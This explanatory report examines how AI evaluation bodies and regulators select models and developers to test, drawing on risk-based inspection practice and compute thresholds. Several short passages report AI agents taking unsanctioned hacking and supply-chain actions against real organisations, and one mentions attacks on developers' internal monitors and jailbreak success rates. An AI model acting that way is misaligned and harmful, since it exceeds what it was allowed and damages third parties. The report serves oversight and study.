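# How AI evaluation bodies should choose which models and developers to scrutinize

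## The selection problem and the idea of risk-based regulation

An AI evaluation tests an artificial intelligence model by giving it questions or tasks under controlled conditions and recording what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Companies evaluate the models they build, and outside organisations called evaluation bodies also test models for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards or harmful behaviour. Some of these bodies are government AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No evaluation body has the staff to test every model in depth, so each must choose which models and companies to examine.

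Public inspectorates, which check whether sites or firms meet rules on safety, pollution, food or finance, have faced the same decision for decades. Many now estimate the risk that each site or firm poses and send inspectors where the estimate is highest. This is called risk-based regulation.

### Models, developers and the shortage of testing time

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. Training runs the program on huge amounts of data and gradually adjusts these numbers. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models with more training compute have tended to be more capable, so it gives a rough idea of a model's ability before anyone has tested it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

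The developer is the organisation that trains the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies.

Evaluation bodies can scrutinize a model by testing what it does, or a developer by examining how the company guards its model weights, what it tests before release, how it uses unreleased models internally and how it responds when someone reports a flaw. Neither kind of scrutiny can replace the other, because a careful company can train a very dangerous model and a careless one may only ever train weak models.

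The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British institute's first year, describes the main evaluation methods. Automated evaluations give a model sets of questions or longer tasks, and a second model often marks the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent evaluations give the model software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden string of text in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Computers do most of the work in automated and agent evaluations, while red teaming and uplift studies take up the time of people who are hard to find.

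The AI Security Institute arranged these methods in tiers. A light, automated round took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A standard round with some manual work took one to two weeks, and a full one with extensive red teaming could take several weeks. Access is also a constraint, because the institute wanted a version of each model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and conversations with the developer's own testers, and it depended on the developer for all three. The time before a release can also be short, so the institute wrote and approved its experiments and draft reports before a model arrived. In that first year it published results for four large language models and ran several tests before release.

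A simple example shows how limited evaluation capacity is. Suppose a body has four teams that each test for 45 weeks a year. That gives it 180 evaluator-weeks, where an evaluator-week is one week of work by one team. If a deep assessment takes six evaluator-weeks in each of four risk areas, every model needs 24 and the body can cover seven models a year. If a light check takes one evaluator-week per area, it can cover 45. The numbers are invented, but the durations are in line with the institute's tiers.

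### From the Hampton Review to the OECD

Under risk-based regulation, regulators explicitly assess the risk each site or firm poses and allocate inspection and enforcement accordingly. Individual inspectorates were experimenting with this in the 1990s, but it became general policy in Britain through a review by the businessman Philip Hampton, which the Chancellor of the Exchequer commissioned in 2004. Hampton was asked to find ways to reduce the cost of inspection to firms without weakening protection.

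Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, counted 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together made more than 3 million inspections a year. Thirty-six of the national bodies used some form of risk assessment, but only 25 visited good performers less often or asked them for less paperwork. Elsewhere, inspections followed habit and fixed rules. The Environment Agency had to visit every licensed waste site at least quarterly, and auditors found its staff inspecting one pet cemetery eight times a year. After the Agency began to score waste sites by risk, its annual inspections of them fell from 125,000 to 84,000.

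One of Hampton's examples shows both the appeal of risk-based regulation and a problem with it. In 2002–03 local trading standards officers checked 22 per cent of alcohol measures, in 370,000 inspections, and found 2 per cent of them inaccurate. They checked only 10 per cent of traders' weights, in 18,600 inspections, and found 6 per cent inaccurate. Hampton argued that checking 5 per cent of the alcohol measures and 20 per cent of the weights would have meant a quarter of a million fewer inspections. But at constant error rates, officers would also have found fewer inaccurate devices, about 3,900 instead of 8,500. The proposal is still defensible, because alcohol measures mostly err in the customer's favour and missing a faulty one does little harm. But that defence depends on how serious each fault is, which error rates don't measure.

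Hampton recommended that every regulator base its enforcement on comprehensive risk assessment, that "no inspection should take place without a reason", and that the savings go towards advice for firms. The review estimated that inspections could be cut by up to a third. The aim of cutting inspections does not apply to AI, because evaluation bodies have no surplus to cut and doing fewer would not be a sign of success. They can still use the method of ranking by risk.

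The British government accepted all 35 recommendations in the 2005 Budget, according to Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators*. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) reported that all UK regulators had a statutory duty to develop and use risk-based frameworks. It also found that regulators copied one another across borders. Australia's prudential regulator based its model on the Canadian and British ones, and Portugal's environmental inspectorate combined Irish and Dutch designs.

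International guidance followed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Regulatory Policy and Governance* (2012). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, advised governments to consider risk-based approaches when they design and enforce compliance strategies. In a less often noticed clause, it also advised them to judge risk strategies by their capacity to help avoid catastrophic or systemic risks, and to build the lessons of failures and close calls into their risk systems. In a later toolkit for inspectorates, the OECD addressed the trap in the trading standards example, warning that high risk is very different from a high likelihood of violation.

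### The steps of a risk-based system

No two systems are identical, but Black and Baldwin found that they share a core. This core has five steps with the revision that they and Hampton both call for.

1. *State the objectives.* The inspectorate decides what it is protecting, such as river water or bank deposits, and how much failure it will tolerate. Black and Baldwin call this tolerance the regulator's risk appetite, and observe that political considerations often settle it in the end.
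2. *Identify the risks.* The inspectorate works out which events would defeat its objectives. It usually separates inherent risk, which comes from the nature and location of the activity, from management and control risk, which depends on how well the firm keeps the activity in check.
3. *Score the sites or firms.* The common model multiplies the probability of a harm by its impact. A site with a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of size 100 scores 10. A site with a 1 per cent chance of causing harm of size 5,000 scores 50 and ranks higher, although it is less likely to go wrong. The result, a risk score, may be a number or a category. Some regulators use three traffic-light colours, and the UK's Financial Services Authority had fifteen categories.
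4. *Link the scores to resources.* Firms with high scores get more frequent or deeper inspections, and firms with low scores get fewer.
5. *Revise.* The inspectorate compares old scores with later events and changes the method where it went wrong. Some regulators go back after a year to see whether the risks they expected at a firm had emerged.

The division in the second step fits AI well. What a model can do is the inherent risk, and the developer's security, safeguards and release decisions are the controls. Publishing the weights takes away most of those controls, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved.

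### Other ways to choose

An inspectorate can also visit everyone at fixed intervals. The Gaming Board for Great Britain had a policy of inspecting every casino twelve times a year and every bingo club three times. Such a rule is easy to defend and doesn't require the inspectorate to judge where the danger lies, but it puts as much effort into the safest casino as into the worst. The equivalent for AI would be to test every major release to the same depth.

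Inspecting in response to complaints and accidents directs effort to places where somebody has already seen trouble. Hampton reported that roughly half of inspections in the Health and Safety Executive's field operations were reactive. The OECD advises inspectorates to keep reactive inspections a minority and to assess whether each complaint is credible and serious before sending anyone. Relying on complaints and accidents is a bigger problem for AI, because a first incident could be very harmful and outsiders have little chance to complain about a model that a company uses only internally.

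A third option is to choose firms at random. This wastes visits on safe firms, but it can expose errors in the inspectorate's assumptions because the selection doesn't depend on them. Hampton wanted every risk-based system to include a small random element, both to find such errors and so that firms tempted to break the rules would know that an inspector might come.

Malcolm Sparrow, an American scholar of regulation, starts from harms instead of firms. He advises regulators to "pick important problems and fix them". The regulator identifies one harm, sets up a project with its own staff and methods, and pursues the harm wherever it occurs. An evaluation body using this approach might choose a single weakness, such as safeguards that fail when a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and test every developer's models for it. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving priorities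 in risk-based regulation*, compare the two approaches and conclude that Sparrow's does not avoid the selection problem. Someone still has to decide which problems are important, and that decision is as political as choosing which risks to score.

### What critics have found wrong with it

Risk scores look more objective than they are, because a number can hide the doubts of the official who entered it. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012), an article on how regulators treat low-ranked sites, calls telling low risks from high ones "an art rather than a science". The article reports that some regulators checked earlier assessments against later events and found that their supervisors routinely overrated the quality of firms' internal controls by about 30 per cent. This kind of error matters a good deal for AI, because any score for a developer will depend on judgements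 about the company's internal controls.

Regulators also tend to focus on what they already know how to measure. Baldwin and Black give the example of regulators before the 2007–9 financial crisis, who examined the stability of individual banks but failed to recognise the danger in the connections between them. A scoring framework can make this worse, because officials who follow it are safe from criticism and have little reason to pursue a danger it omits. Black and Baldwin call this habit "model myopia". An evaluation body with good automated tests for hacking and poor ones for the manipulation of users would be similarly tempted to focus on hacking.

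The regulator's fear of blame is harder to see from outside. In *A theory of risk colonisation*, Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) distinguish societal risks, which threaten people or the environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator's own standing. They argue that managing societal risks exposes regulators to blame, and that regulators then begin to manage the blame as well, until the two tasks are difficult to separate. Risk scoring makes this easier because, as Black and Baldwin explain, "high risk" in practice usually means a high risk to the agency's objectives. Resources distort the label further, since departments inflate their own risk ratings to win staff, and an agency may declare only as many high risks as it has people to deal with.

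Risk-based regulation, as Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues describe it, tries to limit harms that exceed an acceptable level rather than prevent every harm. Regulators do get blamed for the harms this approach tolerates. Politicians can accept it in principle and then drop it once a harm makes the news. *Accounting for failure*, a study of risk-based regulation in Britain's National Health Service, cites the 2014 floods on the Somerset Levels, when the prime minister disavowed the Environment Agency's risk-based approach.

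These criticisms are better read as reasons to check particular parts of a score than as reasons to go without one. Inspectorates could never enforce every rule at every site, and an inspectorate without a score still chooses what to enforce, but its choices are less visible.

### Where AI differs from inspected industries

The most obvious difference is that AI evaluation bodies have far fewer organisations to scrutinize. British inspectorates deal with thousands or hundreds of thousands of premises, and a score that is wrong about some of them can still be right on average. Only a small number of companies train frontier models, so evaluation bodies have no large group of similar firms on which to calibrate a score, and a single misjudged developer may be a sizeable share of the field.

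Evaluation bodies also have little history to learn from. The Health and Safety Executive receives so many reports of slips and trips at work that it can identify where they are likely to happen next. Black and Baldwin contrast such cases with rare events, where past data can't support a reliable probability and the regulator faces uncertainty instead of calculable risk. The AI harms that worry evaluation bodies most, such as help with a biological weapon, are uncertain in this sense, so any probability entered for them in a formula is an informed guess. The OECD's advice about close calls seems most useful here, since near misses will be more common than disasters.

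AI models also change faster than most things that inspectors check. Developers release new ones every few months, and a model's abilities can change after release. The AI Security Institute lists changes that could justify a new test: added tools such as web search, access to fine-tuning (further training by users), and outsiders finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. An inspectorate in another field might safely leave a score alone for a year, but a year-old score for an AI model may describe one that nobody uses any more, or one that can do much more than it could when evaluators tested it.

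The possible harm from an AI model also has no clear geographic limit. Environmental inspectorates include a site's location in its risk score because most pollution does its worst damage nearby, but a model's users may be in any country, and copies of an open-weight model can outlast the company that trained it. This makes it harder to calculate risk as probability times impact. If two analysts' estimates of the worst case differ by a factor of a thousand, that difference will outweigh almost anything either of them learns about the probability that the model will cause it.

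Unlike a factory inspector, who can be in only one place at a time, AI evaluators can run many copies of a model in parallel, put the same questions to every model on their list and repeat the tests when something changes. The AI Security Institute did a version of this in its first year, periodically running its automated and agent tests on publicly available models to have a baseline for comparison. An evaluation body can therefore base part of its risk score on direct measurement of every model it can access, whereas an inspectorate often has to infer risk from a firm's size, sector and record. But running more copies does not speed up red teaming or uplift studies, which need people. The institute also treated it as an open question how well light tests predict the results of deep ones, and in particular how often they produce false negatives, passing a model as safe when a longer examination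 would have found it dangerous.

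## How AI evaluation bodies choose today

Few evaluation bodies have explained publicly how they choose what to test. The UK AI Security Institute, which has given one of the fuller accounts, looks for the most capable models. In the United States, CAISI tests American models whose developers have agreed to testing and publishes reports on Chinese models. In June 2026, President Trump also ordered a classified test of models' hacking ability. Evaluators outside government depend heavily on what developers offer them.

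### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 and had about two dozen researchers three months later, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). In October 2024 it said it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general-purpose capability. Training compute is one way to identify such systems in advance. Lawmakers have similarly used compute and company revenue to decide which models and developers a law covers.

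The institute conceded that this was "not perfect and could miss other systems that may pose risk". For example, a small model trained on biological data might help with a weapon while doing badly at everything else. A model some way behind the frontier might also do more harm than the leading model if its weights are public. The institute said it wanted a better method that would pick out systems capable of a worrying jump in ability.

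The institute ranked models by how capable they were likely to be, and chose the hazards to test for separately. Among hazards, it gave priority to the risks with the greatest potential for harm, to subjects where a government has special expertise, such as national security, and to work that others were not already doing. This produced four areas: misuse (mainly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, autonomous systems, and safeguards.

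The models UK AISI has tested since then mostly fit the criterion. With its American counterpart, it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, publishing the results in November and December 2024 respectively. A year later it examined three more Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5, for misalignment, or behaviour the developer did not intend. In spring 2026 it measured the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. All of these models came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

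The institute has also worked on models that the criterion would not have selected. In July 2026 it compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, and found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. That lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 it published a study of safeguards for open-weight protein models, which are specialised systems that would not rank on general capability. These projects fill part of the gap that the institute admitted to in 2024, although researching a type of model is different from routinely checking each new one.

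Some of the institute's work is on developers' controls. In July 2026 it described how one of its teams had been testing frontier companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them.

Incidents also seem to influence the choice. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services the target relies on. On 28 September it published an evaluation showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The investigation and the evaluation covered similar subjects, which suggests that the incident influenced what the institute chose to evaluate.

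On 12 October 2026 the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, guidance on the problems facing frontier developers and the technical practices they most urgently need. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, wrote that the guidance is about gaps that appear during the training and evaluation of frontier models. Such guidance helps evaluators decide what to look for inside a company more than which company to look at. But an agreed list of good practices would give them something to score developers against, which a criterion based on capability does not.

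The institute depends on agreements to get closed models before release. In its review of 2025, AISI reported a new research partnership with Google DeepMind and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, under broader memoranda between those companies and the British government. Microsoft followed in May 2026. These agreements do not guarantee access. That September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get access to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The US government had asked developers not to share models with the British before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, the institute could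 not count on early access to the models that best fitted its criterion.

### CAISI's two tracks

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 out of the former US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). Most of the centre's published evaluations carry the older name, CAISI.

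NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a mandate that combines safety testing with industrial policy. The centre makes voluntary agreements with private developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversary countries' AI systems, how widely people adopt them, and the state of international competition. It is also meant to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign systems, and to resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

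The agreements form the first track. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that those with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after their public release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not include every frontier developer. A developer must first sign an agreement before its models can be selected on this track. The agreements give evaluators deeper access than the public has. When CAISI compared American closed models with a Chinese one in July 2026, it ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide the models' capabilities.

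Government purchasing is another, smaller route to selection. NIST lists a memorandum under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the federal procurement agency, evaluate AI that the government is buying, so the buyer's needs determine which AI is evaluated.

The second track consists of public reports on Chinese models. It began with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which cites an instruction in President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan to research and publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Later reports included CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and evaluations of two Moonshot AI models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly produced the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

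| Published | Model | Developer | Standing according to the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated |
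| 17 July 2026 (report dated 8 July) | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Ahead of GLM-5.2 on preliminary cyber tests |

The centre's news list has a later entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026.

Models are eligible for this series based on nationality, and CAISI seems to choose among them by capability, since nearly every model it chose was the strongest Chinese or open-weight model at the time. CAISI could only confirm that ranking after testing, so it must have chosen models by how capable it expected them to be, as the British institute does. It has also become faster. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking appeared 36 days after the model, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days. That assessment was also narrower, because the way the model was hosted limited the evaluators to a selection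 of cyber tests.

It makes sense to give these models special attention because their weights are public and an American agency can't rely on their developers to report problems. Some of the findings also bear directly on safety. In the first report, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI's evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. The American reference models answered 8 per cent.

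But the reports also measure much besides danger, including prices, download counts and how far the models repeat the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Lutnick presented the first report as proof that "American AI dominates". The American models were also better at hacking tasks, which makes them more dangerous if misused for hacking, yet they appear in the series only as points of comparison. CAISI may well test them thoroughly on its other track, but outsiders can't see whether it does.

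In this series, CAISI combines results from many tests into one capability figure, which a selection system could use. The method, borrowed from school examinations, treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the observed successes and failures, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek's.

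The same report shows the risk of relying on published claims to choose what to evaluate. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished, it was level with one released eight months earlier.

### Executive Order 14409 and covered frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It creates a category called the covered frontier model. The order gave the Treasury and the defence and homeland security departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model enters the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service,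 consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director, and then decides whether a model is covered.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which may happen before the public release. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

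Thirty days is a short time for a deep evaluation. If a deep assessment takes six evaluator-weeks per risk area, as in the invented figures used earlier, a body would need two teams working in parallel to finish the cyber tests alone, and six to cover four areas.

The government can't run its benchmark on an unreleased model until the developer volunteers access, so the threshold can only sort the models that developers bring forward. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. It also mentions that the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may therefore not feel entirely free to refuse, even though participation is voluntary.

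Another objection, raised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the decision whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government has a good reason to keep its hacking benchmarks secret, because publishing them would show developers and attackers what it looks for. Reviewers with security clearance could find errors without making the benchmarks public.

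The White House finished its framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models at the start of August 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the framework as voluntary and reported that it was completed weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House then decided not to release the text, and CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September.

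Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, says that CAISI has a role in the framework. It describes a plan under which three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The testers are thus moving closer to AI policymakers, while the rule for choosing what they test remains secret.

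### Other institutes and independent evaluators

The British and American bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Its members have worked together mostly on evaluation methods. For example, members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025 and met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice. Agreement on methods makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't determine who should test which model.

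On 30 October 2026, one member, Japan's AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable of writing attack code as the previous model, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. GLM-5.3 is also the model in the latest entry on CAISSI's list, and the British and American institutes had both already tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Open-weight models attract this attention partly because evaluators can download them without asking anyone. Repeating a test in several countries can expose mistakes, but evaluation capacity is scarce, and three institutes testing one family of models have less capacity to test others.

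Independent evaluators have even less power to demand access to models. METR, an American non-profit, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, a British organisation, tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. Both test public models, but they have relied on developers for access to unreleased ones. OpenAI gave METR's founders, who then worked at the Alignment Research Center, early access to GPT-4 in 2023, and gave Apollo Research access to o1 before its full release in 2024.

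The AI Security Institute has argued that outside evaluators gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to look for. An invited evaluator may meet that standard and still have no say over which model it receives or how long it has to test it. A developer can invite scrutiny of a model it is confident about and withhold another. An invitation is therefore weak evidence of which models are dangerous, although it can lead to a very good test of the model provided.

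### Capability, nationality, access and request

Most of these programmes combine two rules, one that decides which models are eligible and another that picks among them.

| Programme | What makes a model eligible | What decides among eligible models | Is it a risk score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's frontier tests | Access, by agreement or public release | Expected general capability | No, a proxy for one part of risk |
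| CAISI's agreements with developers | Access, by agreement | Whether it is a major new model | No |
| CAISI's public reports | Chinese nationality | Apparent capability | No |
| Covered frontier models | A developer's request | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | Yes, for hacking only |
| METR and Apollo Research, before release | A developer's invitation | The developer's choice | No |

All of these bodies can miss the same model. Suppose an American company trains a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, uses it only internally and declines every voluntary arrangement. The model would be near the top of any capability ranking, but the British institute would have no access to it, CAISI would have no agreement covering it, the NSA could not run its benchmark on it, and no independent evaluator would be invited to test it. Meanwhile, a weaker Chinese model with public weights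 might get three government evaluations.

The designation of covered frontier models is the only one of these rules that amounts to a risk score, because it sorts models by a measured capacity for harm and attaches a consequence to the result. The score is crude because it has only two categories and covers one hazard. A model that could help design a pathogen but is poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The score also measures only what Black and Baldwin call inherent risk, so two models with the same benchmark result would get the same designation even if only one developer guarded its weights closely and watched for misuse.

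UK AISI's criterion is less like a risk score, since it ranks models by expected ability and leaves out the likely size of a harm and the quality of the developer's controls. The institute comes closer to risk-based regulation after it has chosen a model, when a worrying result in a light test leads to a deeper one.

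## Which models and developers are on the list

An evaluation body can use risk scores to rank only the models and developers it knows about and has decided to cover. Most lists start from a scope threshold, a cut-off for inclusion based on a measure such as training compute or revenue. Mistakes at this stage are harder to notice than a bad score, because a dangerous model left off the list never appears in the ranking.

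### The thresholds in use

| What it measures | Where it appears | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute and revenue | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, with its agreed amendments | More than 10^26 FLOP, and developer revenue above $500 million a year |
| Measured capability | EU AI Act; covered frontier models in the US | Level with the most advanced models; a classified cyber benchmark |
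| Number of users | EU AI Act, as one ground for designation | 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| Research spending | Proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan, discussed below | For example, $1 billion a year |

The European Union's AI Act adds duties for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments), so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

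The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers estimate their compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer can argue that its model is, exceptionally, less capable than the compute suggests, but it can't get the model off the list by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission regards safeguards as ways of managing a risk that still exists, so in effect the EU lists models by inherent risk and looks at the developer's controls afterwards.

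The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, its types of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its reach. A model is presumed to have a large reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. User numbers are a fair guide to how many people a common fault would affect, but a poor one to hazards where one user is enough, such as help with a weapon. Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

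California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bases its requirements on both training compute and company revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish some information about new models and report serious incidents. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring its definitions close to California's. The revenue test spares universities and small firms the stricter requirements, but a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell could also avoid them while training a very capable model.

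Measured capability is the criterion closest to what evaluators care about. Under the EU AI Act it is the formal test, and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as the field advances. But somebody has to test a model before it can go on the list, and the Commission has been slow to say how. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early 2026 that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on systemic-risk criteria.

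That review is overdue. Under Recital 111 of the Act (as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the figure is an "initial threshold" for the Commission to adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. A higher threshold would shorten the list, but it would also exclude more of the models described below.

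### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Unlike the British and American institutes, the AI Office doesn't need a developer's invitation to evaluate a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* lets it do so when the developer's written answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office can also bring in independent experts. A draft regulation, summarised in LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, would let the Commission demand access to source code, model weights and infrastructure.

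So far the AI Office has mostly asked developers questions. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office describes technical dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve, including fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and orders to withdraw a model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) put the number of companies questioned at more than 30. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI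 agents that had hacked outside organisations.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With tens of models over the threshold, 36 people can't examine each one closely, so a model on the list won't necessarily be evaluated.

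The guidelines do contain one rule for choosing among listed developers. Those that have not signed the EU's code of practice may get more requests for information and model access, because the Office knows less about how they comply. That reason is sensible, but the rule also gives signatories a lighter burden before anyone has established that they keep their promises, although the Office says it will monitor whether they do.

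### What compute thresholds miss

*Distilled models.* In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines don't count the larger model's training compute. They do count the compute used to generate non-public training data, even data the developer later discards, but this is usually much less. Suppose one company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second company uses 10^24 FLOP to generate private examples with it and 2 × 10^24 to train a small model on them. The small model counts as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, regardless of how much it has learned from the larger one.

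The result may be different if the same company trains the original model and distills it. The guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's life, and mention distillation as a technique that makes the boundaries between models hard to draw. A company's own small version might therefore stay on the list with the original while a competitor's equally capable copy is left off. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

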